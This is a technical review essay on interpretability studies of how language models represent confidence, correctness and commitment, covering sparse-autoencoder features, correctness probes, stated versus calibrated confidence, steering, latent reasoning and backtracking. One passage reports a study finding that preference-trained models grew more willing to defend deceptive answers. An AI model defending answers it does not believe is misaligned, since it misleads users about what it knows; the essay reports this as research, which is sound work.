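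| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A | B |
| Uncertain | C | D |

A feature that is stronger in C than in A is linked to uncertainty, since the answers in both groups are correct. A feature that is stronger in B than in A is linked to incorrectness, since both groups are confident. Features that meet both conditions are labelled mixed. The labelling does not use group D.

The researchers then suppressed features by subtracting their contributions from the original activation at the last token. The table gives the results for Llama.

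| Kind of feature | Number found | Effect of suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | The worst single feature, in the last layer, cost 10.2 points of accuracy |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | 68% of the 137 tested had almost no effect on accuracy |
| Mixed | 102 | Suppressing 55 together cut entropy from 0.82 to 0.21 and raised accuracy by 1.1 points |

Patel and colleagues draw three conclusions that are stronger than their evidence: uncertainty features are essential, incorrectness features do nothing, and mixed features are harmful.

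Among 160 uncertainty features, the largest accuracy loss from suppressing a single feature was 10.2 points. Suppressing any one of 63 others lowered entropy without reducing accuracy. Suppressing all 63 together cut entropy by 0.38 nats and hardly changed accuracy. Many uncertainty features are therefore not essential for accuracy.

Most of the incorrectness features may be mislabelled. When the researchers divided confident from uncertain questions at the median instead, only 7.5% of these features kept their label, and most of the others became mixed. By comparison, 90% of the mixed features kept theirs. The "incorrectness only" label therefore often meant just that the first test had failed to detect a link with uncertainty.

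Some of the features may not be linked to incorrectness either. The researchers tested thousands of features at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. In 10,000 two-sided tests with no real differences, about 250 features would appear significantly more active on wrong answers by chance. That would also explain why a classifier trained on these features predicted correctness at close to chance.

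The result for mixed features is better supported. As a control, the researchers suppressed the same number of random active features in each layer, chosen with the same screening rule. Accuracy was 61.96% and entropy 0.818, almost the same as with no suppression (61.91% and 0.824). But suppressing these random features barely changed the output, so a stricter test would use controls that disturb the model as much as suppressing the mixed features does. Luo and colleagues matched their controls this way for steering vectors.

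The result also depended heavily on the screening rule, which kept features that lowered entropy without lowering accuracy when suppressed alone. When the researchers selected mixed features only for lowering entropy, 86 passed. Suppressing them together lowered accuracy by 10.8 points, so mixed features are not harmful as a class.

It is also doubtful that suppressing the 55 chosen features improved the model. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points, from about 62% to about 63%, which is about 77 more right answers out of 7,021. Entropy fell by 75%, from 0.82 to 0.21. If the three losing options always shared their probability equally, the top answer's probability would have risen from about 0.76 to about 0.96, far more than accuracy did, so the model became much more overconfident. In Gemma, accuracy rose by 0.2 points, or about 14 questions, while entropy fell by almost half.

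Researchers can remove most of a model's uncertainty and leave most of its answers as accurate as before, which separates uncertainty from correctness in a limited but useful way. Removing entropy neurons can have a similar effect. This separation doesn't show that the removed features represented needless doubt.

The mixed features were also the best at predicting errors. Three of them in layer 18 predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 for output entropy. A classifier using these features could raise accuracy to 81% by limiting the model to the 53% of questions it was predicted to answer correctly. Offering the model "I don't know" as a fifth option raised accuracy only to 64%, with 91% of questions answered. Since entropy has the higher AUROC, a cut-off on entropy might do as well as the features.

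### Correctness in a few dimensions

Single features may be the wrong place to look for correctness. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched whole activations instead, in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The paper uses "confidence" to mean the model's internal representation of correctness, not its stated confidence or output probabilities.

Their main dataset was TruthfulQA, which contains 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Each question comes with correct and incorrect answers. The researchers gave the model both kinds of answer as if it had written them, and trained a probe on the activation at the last token. The probe therefore classified answers supplied to the model rather than ones it had chosen.

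These probes reached an AUROC of between 0.80 and 0.97. The researchers then used partial least squares to reduce the activations to a few dimensions that vary with correctness. Performance peaked at between two and eight dimensions, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.95 depending on the model. Within this small space, a very simple rule matched a trained probe:

score = e^(−distance to correct mean) / (e^(−distance to correct mean) + e^(−distance to incorrect mean))

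An activation at distance 1 from the average correct example and distance 2 from the average incorrect one would score 0.73. Using two or three averages for each group made the rule less accurate. Correct and incorrect answers seem to form two overlapping clouds of similar shape, offset from each other.

The small subspace leaves out some of the signal. In GPT-2, for example, AUROC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32, but the ordinary probe, which used all 768 dimensions and a penalty on large weights, reached 0.80. Cho and colleagues take the decline beyond eight dimensions as evidence that the other dimensions contain nothing useful, but it probably happens because later PLS directions tend to fit noise.

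#### Do these dimensions affect the model?

Steering Qwen2-7B along the probe's direction changed its error rate on TruthfulQA from 56% to 52% with the strongest push towards correctness, and to 61% with the strongest push away. Steering along random directions changed it by less than one point. Across six models, the gap between a model's lowest and highest error rates was between 2.8 and 10 points, so the direction has a real but modest influence on answers.

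The researchers used distributed alignment search to count the causal dimensions. This method learns a rotation of activation space so that swapping k coordinates between a correct and an incorrect example reverses the predicted correctness. They tested five models, each at one layer, and the best k was between one and five.

The limit of five dimensions is less strict than it sounds. In Llama-3.2-3B, exchanging three dimensions gave nearly the same AUROC (0.944) as exchanging 32 (0.935). The experiment also measured predicted correctness rather than the model's actual answer, which might depend on more dimensions.

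#### One direction or one for each dataset?

A probe trained only on TruthfulQA did poorly on three other datasets, with an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66. On a fourth, HaluEval, it scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so it tended to rate wrong answers above right ones. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached about 0.98 or more. In one model, the directions for TruthfulQA and HaluEval were almost at right angles, with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.08.

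Training on several datasets at once raised the average on unseen datasets to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models tested, but hardly helped in GPT-2. A plausible explanation is that each dataset has its own signs of a wrong answer, such as resembling a popular myth, and a probe trained on one dataset learns those signs along with anything more general. Training on several datasets makes the probe rely more on what they share.

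The results also help explain why Patel and colleagues found so little in single features. When Cho and colleagues examined a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small, no feature explained more than 6% of the variance in correctness, while linear probes explained over 35%. This check covered only layer 6, and probes worked best at layer 11. Still, a direction can combine hundreds of weak features into a good prediction, so a lack of strong incorrectness features doesn't mean the information is missing.

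#### Is this signal separate from uncertainty?

Correctness seems to be a separate direction from uncertainty on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions chosen to invite confident mistakes. In four models, output entropy predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.51 or 0.52, while probes reached 0.80 to 0.94.

The difference between the internal measure and the model's output nearly disappears on ordinary questions. P(True) is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether an answer is true. In Qwen2-7B, it had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three standard datasets, similar to the internal measure's 0.91 to 0.97. The model's internal correctness signal and its output can therefore differ on misconceptions, but they seem to agree most of the time.

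### Does stated confidence measure correctness or commitment?

Neither of these studies measured commitment. In June 2026 Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind compared it directly with correctness in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. The experiment had three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate prompt, it sees its answer and states how confident it is, either in one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100.
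3. In another prompt, it decides whether to show the answer to a user or withhold it and say "I don't know".

The first two steps don't mention the third. Commitment here means choosing to show the answer.

Kumaran also calculated a measure from the model's probabilities at the first step:

calibrated confidence = softmax(logits / T), read at the chosen answer

T is chosen on a separate set of questions to make the probabilities match accuracy as closely as possible. It was between 3.4 and 7.8 for the models that answered without reasoning first. With two options and T = 5, a lead of 10 logits would be divided by 5, giving a probability of 0.88 instead of more than 0.999.

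Each measure then had to predict two outcomes, whether the answer was right and whether the model withheld it. The decision-truth gap is the difference:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

Four models without reasoning on two sets of multiple-choice questions gave eight comparisons.

| Measure | Median gap | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten classes | +0.13 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
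| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | +0.20 | −0.05 to +0.25 |
| Calibrated log-probability | +0.02 | −0.06 to +0.14 |

The second row leaves out one comparison in which over 98% of the answers were 100. Stated confidence in ten classes predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the calibrated measure. In 16 further comparisons with reasoning models, the median gap for stated confidence was +0.16.

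#### Two explanations for the gap

Stated confidence can predict a model's decisions to answer better than it predicts correctness, even if it is purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model withholds every answer it rates below 50% and gives the rest. Its ratings then predict its decisions perfectly, but they can't predict correctness perfectly unless the model never misjudges an answer.

Kumaran therefore compared two accounts. In the first, stated confidence is a noisy reading of the evidence for the answer. In the second, it is the sum of that evidence and a separate readiness to commit that is unrelated to correctness. To distinguish them, Kumaran used the calibrated log-probability as a proxy for the evidence, fitted a straight line to predict stated confidence from it, and kept the residuals. The reverse regression gave the part of the log-probability that stated confidence didn't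 explain.

| What remained | Median AUROC for the decision | Median AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence without the log-probability | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Log-probability without stated confidence | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The remainder of stated confidence predicted what the model would do but not whether it was right. Kumaran argues that this fits only the second account, because under the first the remainder should be noise that predicts neither.

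This argument works only if the noise affects the report and not the decision. Suppose the evidence gives each of two answers a 60% chance of being right, but the model rates one at 80% and the other at 40%, so it shows the first and withholds the second. The errors of +20 and −20 points predict the decisions perfectly and don't predict correctness, even though both ratings are just bad estimates of correctness. If the same error affects both the report and the decision, the two accounts are the same equation with different names for the extra term.

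The result still shows that stated confidence and later decisions share an influence that has little to do with whether the answer is correct. That influence could be a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief that the model then acts on. The log-probability is also an imperfect measure of the evidence. Kumaran measured it when the model first answered, whereas stated confidence and the decision both came after the model had reread its answer, which might make those two more alike.

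Varying the penalty for mistakes would help to distinguish a belief about correctness from readiness to commit, because only the readiness should depend on how bad an error would be. When Kumaran removed from the decision prompt a warning that it is better to be safe than sorry, GPT-4o withheld 35% of its answers on one dataset instead of 72%. The models had stated their confidence in a separate prompt, so this change couldn't show whether a higher penalty would have lowered their stated confidence too.

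Other evidence suggests that belief and commitment can change separately. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asked models what they believed and how strongly they would defend an answer if challenged. After preference training, models reported being more willing to defend deceptive answers, but their reported beliefs changed little. This fits Kumaran's suggestion that ordinary training may reward a confident or cautious manner without tying it closely to the truth. Both measures are self-reports, though, so they have some of the same weaknesses as stated confidence.

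### The state just after the answer

Kumaran next looked for the decision inside Gemma 4 31B, using the activation at the token immediately after the answer, before the model received the decision prompt. Kumaran trained one probe on this activation to predict whether the answer was correct and another to predict whether the model would later withhold it.

The decision probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 in layer 38. Combining all three confidence measures gave about 0.82, so the activation contained information about the decision that the measures did not capture. The correctness probe reached about 0.66. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the decision probe reached 0.68 and the correctness probe 0.53, so most of the decision signal appeared after that point.

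The activations also fell into two groups along the decision probe's direction. The smaller group made up 15.7% of cases, close to the 15.3% of answers that the model later withheld. Gemma 3 27B gave similar results, with an AUROC of 0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness.

The two probe directions had a cosine of −0.01 in Gemma 4 and about −0.03 in Gemma 3. This is less informative than it looks, partly for the reasons in the two-entry example. The two labels were also almost unrelated in this experiment, since Gemma 4 withheld 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones. In addition, the correctness probe was weak, which makes its direction noisy. The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is better evidence because it shows that the activation predicts the decision well but correctness poorly.

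*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found a related signal at the same kind of position. A probe trained to predict whether a model would later approve its own answer had these correlations with other measures:

| Measure | Correlation with the probe |
|---|---|
| The model's later check of its answer | 0.91 |
| Stated confidence | 0.60 |
| Correctness | 0.46 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.21 |

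The first figure is high partly because the probe was trained on that check. The other figures are more informative. The signal is more closely related to stated confidence than to correctness, as in Kumaran's results, but more closely related to correctness than to the answer's log-probability. It may therefore contain some evidence about the truth that the log-probability lacks. At least in this experiment, the signal seems better described as an imperfect self-assessment than as a readiness to commit that is unrelated to the truth.

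#### Does changing stated confidence change the decision?

For a causal test in Gemma 4, Kumaran calculated two difference-in-means directions. One compared answers with high and low stated confidence, and the other compared high and low log-probability confidence. The directions overlapped, with a cosine similarity between 0.35 and 0.48 in layers 31 to 40. Kumaran removed the overlap by keeping only the part of each direction at right angles to the other.

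The steering experiment added vectors along these remaining parts at the last token of the decision prompt, each 12% as long as the activation. Pushing towards low stated confidence made the model withhold more answers. Pushing towards high stated confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already showed about 85% of its answers without steering. Steering with the part specific to log-probability also changed the decision.

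The experiment supports two partly separate influences on commitment, one associated with the model's stated confidence and the other with its probabilities. However, Kumaran compared the steered model with an unsteered one, not with one steered along a matched random direction. Kumaran also didn't repeat the test in Gemma 3, where the two directions had a cosine of about 0.80 and removing their overlap would leave little. The two influences may therefore be more separate in some models than in others.

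### Is the right signal present but unread?

Three months before Kumaran's paper, Miao and Ungar (2026) gave a different explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They argue that models already contain a good estimate of their accuracy but fail to use it when they state their confidence. On this view, better calibration requires connecting stated confidence to that estimate, without teaching the model anything new about its abilities.

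One study tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It sampled 50 answers to each question and calculated the share that were right. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activation at the end of the question, before the model had answered, predicted this share with a correlation of 0.80. Another probe predicted stated confidence. The cosine between the two probe directions was below 0.04 in every layer.

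Miao and Ungar also ran a more demanding check. They found ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence, then removed one set and tried to predict the other property. Without the accuracy directions, the probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its explained variance. Without the stated-confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72–96%. The model can therefore represent each property largely without the other's directions. The two sets are not completely independent, since their best-matched combinations had a correlation of up to 0.40.

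#### What happens when the model has to solve the problem too?

Miao and Ungar found that the relationship between the confidence and accuracy directions depended on the prompt. They computed each direction as a difference in means, one between high and low confidence and the other between high and low accuracy. When the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, the two directions had a cosine of up to +0.26. When it also asked the model to solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63.

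They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem looks like confidence inside the model. Their set-up makes that unlikely. They prompted the model to give its rating before the solution and took activations at the end of the prompt, so the directions had already reversed before the model wrote any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem may have changed what high and low ratings meant, or which questions received them.

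#### Can steering close the gap?

To improve calibration, Miao and Ungar first used the accuracy probe to estimate how likely the model was to answer a question correctly. They then used a steering vector to raise or lower the model's stated confidence until it was close to that estimate. They built the vector by comparing activations for the same question under instructions to be cautious and instructions to be confident.

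Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping cases by confidence. On mathematics problems, it fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen.

This shows that the probe makes good estimates and that steering can control the number the model states. It is weaker evidence that the model has a signal it should have used when stating its confidence, because reporting the probe's estimate directly, without steering, would probably be about as well calibrated. The estimate may also reflect how hard the question seems more than whether a particular answer is right, since the probe takes its input from an activation before the model has written an answer.

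#### Three reasons for a poor report

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) separates three cases that people can easily confuse:

- **Miscalibration:** the model's output ranks cases correctly, but a fixed bias puts too many on one side of the threshold. Adjusting the scale is enough.
- **Misalignment:** a probe can read the right answer from the activation, but the output hardly reflects it. Fixing this requires access to the activations.
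- **Absence:** neither the probe nor the output contains the information, so there is nothing to recover.

Miao and Ungar's argument depends on the second case, but some of the evidence for unread signals fits the first better. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Forecasts stated at 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 were right 44% of the time. Forecasts with the higher stated probability were still right more often, so converting 0.93 to 0.70 and 0.75 to 0.44 would remove much of the error.

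In other examples, the information had reached the output probabilities but not the model's stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance, and calls this a readout failure. But it also reports that the entropy of the model's output identified correct answers much better than stated confidence did.

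The best evidence that models carry signals they don't use may come from errors partway through a calculation. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that probes could detect when a model was working from a corrupted intermediate step, but the model's stated confidence didn't reflect the error. That confidence seemed to depend on whether the final output looked plausible. The paper warns that detecting such a state doesn't mean one can predict what the model will do.

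#### Where the two explanations differ

Miao and Ungar agree with Kumaran that stated confidence is a poor guide to correctness and that models contain information missing from their words. But Miao and Ungar see stated confidence as a failed report of the model's accuracy, while Kumaran thinks it reflects something else, which the model's later decisions also follow.

Kumaran's results for Gemma 4 limit the case for an unread signal. The correctness probe did no better than the three confidence measures combined, so it added no information about correctness beyond what was in the model's outputs. But the log-probability alone had an AUROC of 0.66, against 0.53 for stated confidence in ten classes. The stated confidence therefore left out useful information, which a user with access to the model's probabilities could have recovered without a probe.

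The two studies also used "correctness" in different ways, as did the studies of features and subspaces.

| Study | What counted as correct | When researchers read the activation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | The model's own choice | Before the answer | AUROC 0.79 from three features |
| Cho and colleagues | An answer supplied by the researchers | End of that answer | AUROC 0.80–0.97 |
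| Miao and Ungar | The share of 50 sampled answers that were right | Before the answer | Correlation 0.80 |
| Kumaran | The model's own choice | After the answer | AUROC 0.66 in Gemma 4 |

These figures aren't directly comparable, but the pattern makes sense. A model can probably recognise a false answer supplied by someone else more easily than a mistake it has just made, because it has already rejected the wrong options it could easily recognise. The success rate on a question is also easier to predict if the questions vary widely in difficulty. So a model could be good at predicting which questions it finds hard, as Miao and Ungar argue, and still be poor at telling which of its answers are wrong.

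### What happens when the user pushes back?

All the results so far come from single answers. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) followed four measures of confidence through conversations in which a user asked again, agreed, disagreed or supplied another answer. The measures were stated confidence, the likelihood of the answer's tokens, P(True) and a correctness probe. Tran fitted the probe to first answers and left it unchanged after that.

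The four measures didn't move together, although they should have if they all reflected a single belief. In Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy stayed the same, while token likelihood often rose. P(True) barely moved except when the user talked the model out of a correct answer, in which case it fell by 0.85 on average.

The correctness probe's output rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one, as expected, but it also rose when the model repeated a wrong answer. Tran concludes that in this model the probe tracks persistence, meaning the answer the model keeps, rather than truth. If so, a probe trained only on correctness would partly measure commitment.

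Part of the rise could be an artefact. A probe tends to score wrong answers especially low on the questions used to fit it, and those scores may go back up when the wording changes. Tran checked this with questions the probe hadn't seen. The pattern remained in Qwen2.5-7B but not in four other models, so for now the finding is limited to Qwen2.5-7B. Results from Llama-3-8B gave some support after Tran removed extra text from its answers.

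Persistence is also a questionable measure of commitment. Tran examined 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. Asking up to three more times corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. Yet when Tran gave the model the option to abstain, it did so on 94% of these errors, compared with 62% of the answers that had stayed correct. A study that counts repetition as commitment could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that lets the model abstain.

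## When does a model settle on one answer?

A model that reasons in writing may produce thousands of tokens before answering. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model settled on it at the start, switched to it halfway or kept two answers open until the last sentence. To find out, researchers measure the model's preference at many points as it writes, or intervene at different points and check whether this still changes the answer.

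### Can steering still change the answer?

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, used Forking Paths Analysis to measure how uncertain the final answer is at each token. The model first writes one solution. At every token, the researchers swap in the model's other likely choices, let the model finish the solution many times and record the final answers. Weighting these answers by the probability of each choice gives the outcome distribution at that token, such as 60% for one answer and 40% for another.

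This takes millions of tokens for a single solution, so they analysed only four questions with one small model, Llama-3.2 3B. They picked questions on which the model's most common answer came up in 40–60% of samples. In one, a book that cost 25.00 sells for 25.75, which is a 3% profit, but the model's solution gave a 3% loss. The turning point was token 114, the word "loss", which sharply reduced the chance of reaching the right answer.

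To steer towards a target answer, the researchers took the difference in mean activations between 500 solutions that ended in it and 500 that didn't. They added this vector at every token from a given point on and measured how much this raised the share of ten continuations that reached the target. For "3% profit", steering worked fairly well until token 114 and hardly at all afterwards. Across the four questions, the average correlation between steering success and the target's log probability without steering was 0.64.

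Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best before the model has committed to an answer. That is a fair description, but simple arithmetic would produce much the same pattern. Suppose the vector always adds 2 to the target's log-odds, which is the log of the ratio of its probability to the probability of everything else. A target at 50% would rise to 88%, while a target at 1% would rise only to 7%. The same vector changes the probability less when the outcome is nearly settled, even if the model has not become harder to steer. After token 114, the steered model would also have to contradict the word "loss" in its own text. Comparing how much steering changes the log-odds before and after that token would better test whether the model had become harder to steer.

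In the same study, linear probes were trained to predict the outcome distribution from Llama's activations on ten algebra questions. Their average error (KL divergence) was 0.11 at layer 8. The error was 0.19 for probes on Gemma-2 2B, a different model that read the same text, and 0.85 for a baseline that always predicted the most common answer. Most of the information is therefore in the text itself, and Llama's own activations seem to add some.

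These errors may be too low, because the researchers tested the probes on other tokens from the solutions they had trained on, and neighbouring tokens have similar outcome distributions. The probes for both models had this advantage, so the comparison between the models is fairer, although Gemma is also smaller. Even an accurate probe wouldn't show that Llama carries two answers as separate components, because an activation could represent a 60/40 split as one probability estimate, as in the belief-state experiments.

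### Can one vector carry several answers at once?

A model generating text must choose one token at a time. Some experimental models instead do part of their reasoning in continuous vectors, without turning each step into words. In theory, such a vector could hold several candidate solutions for the model to explore in parallel. Researchers also call this "superposition", though it is different from the superposition hypothesis about features.

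Two methods are common in this research. Soft Thinking needs no extra training. It replaces the usual choice of one token with a blend of token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input:

next input = p(1)·e(1) + p(2)·e(2) + …

Here p(k) is the probability the model gives to token k, and e(k) is that token's embedding. The other method, Coconut, feeds the model's final vector directly back as the next input. Training gradually replaces written steps with these latent steps.

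*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) tested three kinds of model and found signs of superposition only in those trained from scratch to reason this way.

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B with Soft Thinking | Replace one blended input with its most likely token | Activations barely changed (average cosine 0.996) |
| Pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut | Remove the latent steps | Accuracy fell by at most 1 point |
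| A two-layer model trained from scratch with Coconut | Remove the latent steps | Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% |

The Soft Thinking result is weak evidence of how the model would handle a real mixture, because most of the mixtures were almost entirely one token. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, the same as a mixture of 96% one token and 4% another. The researchers therefore also gave Pythia-1B mixtures of random tokens in equal parts. Entropy measured with the logit lens fell sharply in the last layers, but stayed near its maximum in a copy with random weights. This drop developed gradually during pretraining, which they take as evidence that learning to predict the next token teaches a model to commit to one token. Low entropy shows that the model made a definite prediction, but the model might still have carried information about several of the tokens in the mixture.

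The Coconut models solved puzzles with made-up categories. A puzzle might state that every dax is a wug and every wug is a blicket, and ask whether Rex, who is a dax, is a blicket or a gorple. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer had the highest probability from the first step. A version that reasoned in words favoured the correct next category first and the final answer only at the end. The fine-tuned model seems to have found the answer while reading the question and carried it through the latent steps.

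In the models trained from scratch, the correct next category had the most probability, but other possible next categories kept a considerable share. These categories were alternatives for the next step rather than for the final answer.

The fall to 13.8% probably exaggerates how much the two-layer model relied on exploring several routes. Training had taught it to name the first category on the route after one latent step, the second after two, and so on, so with no latent steps it may have named an earlier category. When the researchers trained the same design three times, accuracy averaged 30.9% without latent steps, still far below the 96.0% with them. Wide vectors also mattered more than many layers, since a model with twelve narrow layers and about the same number of parameters reached only 72.4%.

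Two months earlier, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, had reported sustained competition in fine-tuned models. They studied Coconut and a related method, CODI, which trains latent steps to match the activations of a model that reasons in words. They ran each yes-or-no question many times, kept the questions that produced both answers, and calculated

superposition score = min(p(yes), p(no))

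at each of six latent steps. The score is 0.5 when both answers have equal support and 0 when one has all of it.

Li and colleagues got different results depending on how they measured support. When they scored the two written answers with the model's own probabilities, superposition was low at every step, as if the model had committed early. Superposition was much higher when they used a probe on the latent steps, until it dropped clearly at the last step. They conclude that the output settles on an answer before the internal representation does.

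The probe result is weaker evidence than it seems. A probe that can't detect which answer the model favours will give each about 50%, which produces the highest possible score. The researchers also labelled each run by its final answer. If two runs differ only because of later chance events, no probe could separate them at an earlier step, whether or not the model was carrying two answers. The paper describes the probe both as a fixed prompt that turns an activation into word probabilities and as a trained classifier. If it is a trained classifier, poor training alone could raise the score.

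The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that fine-tuned models favour one answer early when measured by the model's own output probabilities, and only Li and colleagues' probe showed competition between answers. The studies differ more on whether latent steps matter. Li and colleagues replaced one step at a time with zeros, which changed 10–20% or more of the answers to school mathematics problems in several models, but mostly under 10% of answers to commonsense questions. The latent steps may therefore be unnecessary for the category puzzles but useful for arithmetic, although some answers may have changed only because a vector of zeros is unlike anything these models normally process.

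A more direct test would be to remove the leading answer's component at a latent step and see whether a specific rival takes over. Neither study did this.

### When does a yes-or-no preference become stable?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured the same kind of preference while an ordinary model wrote text. At each token, they calculated how likely the model would be to state either answer if it had to do so immediately:

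δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

P(yes) is the total probability of a fixed set of phrases that state "yes", and P(no) is the total for phrases that state "no". If only these phrases count, a δ of 2 means "yes" has a probability of 88%. Calculating δ requires no trained probe, but the result depends on which phrases the researchers choose.

Commitment here means the earliest token at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and after which it never switches sides. Suppose positive values favour "yes", δ is −1, 3, −0.5, 2.5, 1 and 4 over six tokens, and the word "yes" appears at the seventh. Commitment comes at the fourth token because δ turns negative at the third. The lead is the number of tokens from commitment to the visible answer, which is 7 − 4 = 3 here.

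The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In the standard task, the model decided whether the sum of four numbers was even and gave its answer at the end of a five-line response.

| Task | Accuracy | Average token where the answer appeared | Average lead in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 100% | 43.1 | 17.4 |
| Same task, different wording | 100% | 53.8 | 19.7 |
| Same task, "affirmative" or "negative" as the answer | 100% | 41.3 | 17.2 |
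| Is one sum larger than another? | 84% | 36.6 | 31.1 |

The score tracked the answer the model was going to give, whether or not that answer was right. Eight wrong answers in the last task also met the definition of commitment, with an average lead of 18.6 tokens.

The definition makes a positive lead almost inevitable, because the lead is at least 1 whenever δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 on the token just before it appears. The size of the lead is therefore more informative than its sign. Even a long lead could be unremarkable if the model had already written the sum, because the text would then determine the verdict. Zhang and colleagues also found shorter, though still positive, leads with a stricter set of templates. The comparison task is the most interesting case because the preference typically became stable about five tokens into the response, before the model could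 have written much of a calculation.

Another concern is that δ might reflect how far the model has got through the five-line template. To check this, the researchers trained a small network to compress each activation into two parts, one for predicting δ and one for predicting position. New probes predicted δ better from the first part and position better from the second. This result held when they repeated the training and disappeared when they shuffled the labels.

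Position alone could not predict the sign of δ, because responses that end in "yes" and "no" pass through the same positions. It could, however, predict how strong the preference had become. The control shows that the activations contain information about the answer as well as position, but the template may still affect when the preference becomes stable.

The researchers found no single direction for δ that worked across prompts. Linear readouts trained and tested on the same kind of prompt had correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 with δ. For a readout trained on other prompts and tested on the reworded prompt, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Steering moved δ slightly but rarely changed the answer. So δ is a good measure of the answer the model is about to output, but the researchers didn't identify a component that determines that answer.

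### Why do reasoning models keep checking the same answer?

Models trained to reason at length often reach an answer, then write "Wait" and start checking it. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studies this behavior in three open models with 32 billion parameters each: Olmo 3, Qwen3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1. It uses over 9,000 reasoning traces on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions.

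The researchers looked for "answer proposals", which are sentences where the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. They used another language model to find these sentences, and about 89% of its selections agreed with the researchers' own labels on a sample.

| Model | Traces with only one unique answer | Average proposals in those traces | Average proposals in all traces |
|---|---|---|---|
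| Olmo 3 | 84.4% | 8.6 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3 | 89.3% | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| R1 Distill | 87.6% | 4.7 | 5.7 |

On average, about 87% of traces contained only one unique answer, while traces overall contained about eight proposals. These figures leave out traces that hit the length limit without a final answer, which may have changed answers more often. Still, when these models backtrack, the competing options are usually to stop with the current answer or to check it again, rather than two different answers that both appear in the trace.

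#### Two directions for stopping

Cheng and colleagues calculated two difference-in-means directions for each model. The commitment direction points from earlier proposals towards final ones. The confidence direction points from low confidence ratings towards high ones. To get these ratings, they added a sentence after each proposal that prompted the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9.

They measured backtracking as the probability that the next token is a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm". These words followed 52–62% of earlier proposals but less than 2% of final ones. They steered a single token in both directions, with vectors about as long as the activation. The table gives the difference between the effects of positive and negative steering.

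| Model | Backtracking: commitment direction | Backtracking: confidence direction | Confidence rating: commitment direction | Confidence rating: confidence direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 0.556 | 0.585 | 1.08 | 4.72 |
| Qwen3 | 0.641 | 0.645 | 1.22 | 4.29 |
| R1 Distill | 0.814 | 0.744 | 0.56 | 6.09 |

The researchers found the confidence direction without using any information about backtracking, yet it changed backtracking about as much as the commitment direction did. However, the commitment direction changed confidence ratings only 9–29% as much as the confidence direction did.

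The two directions were also nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.03. The logit lens suggests why they behave differently. The confidence direction in Olmo 3 promoted words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. The commitment direction in the same model promoted "However" and "But" at its negative end, and the start of the marker that closes the reasoning at its positive end. If the commitment direction mainly controls those words, it could reduce backtracking without making the model more confident. Kumaran argues that stated confidence partly measures readiness to commit, which would make it less surprising that the confidence direction affects stopping.

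Confidence tends to rise during a trace, so the confidence direction might represent position in the trace instead. When the researchers recomputed the direction from high- and low-confidence proposals matched much more closely by position, it kept 89% of its effect on backtracking. They didn't compare either direction with random ones of the same size, which would have been useful with vectors this large. For each model, the table shows the best of five directions, one from each dataset, chosen using the test data. In Olmo 3, the confidence direction from graduate-level science questions had an effect of only 0.24 on backtracking, compared with 0.585 for the best one.

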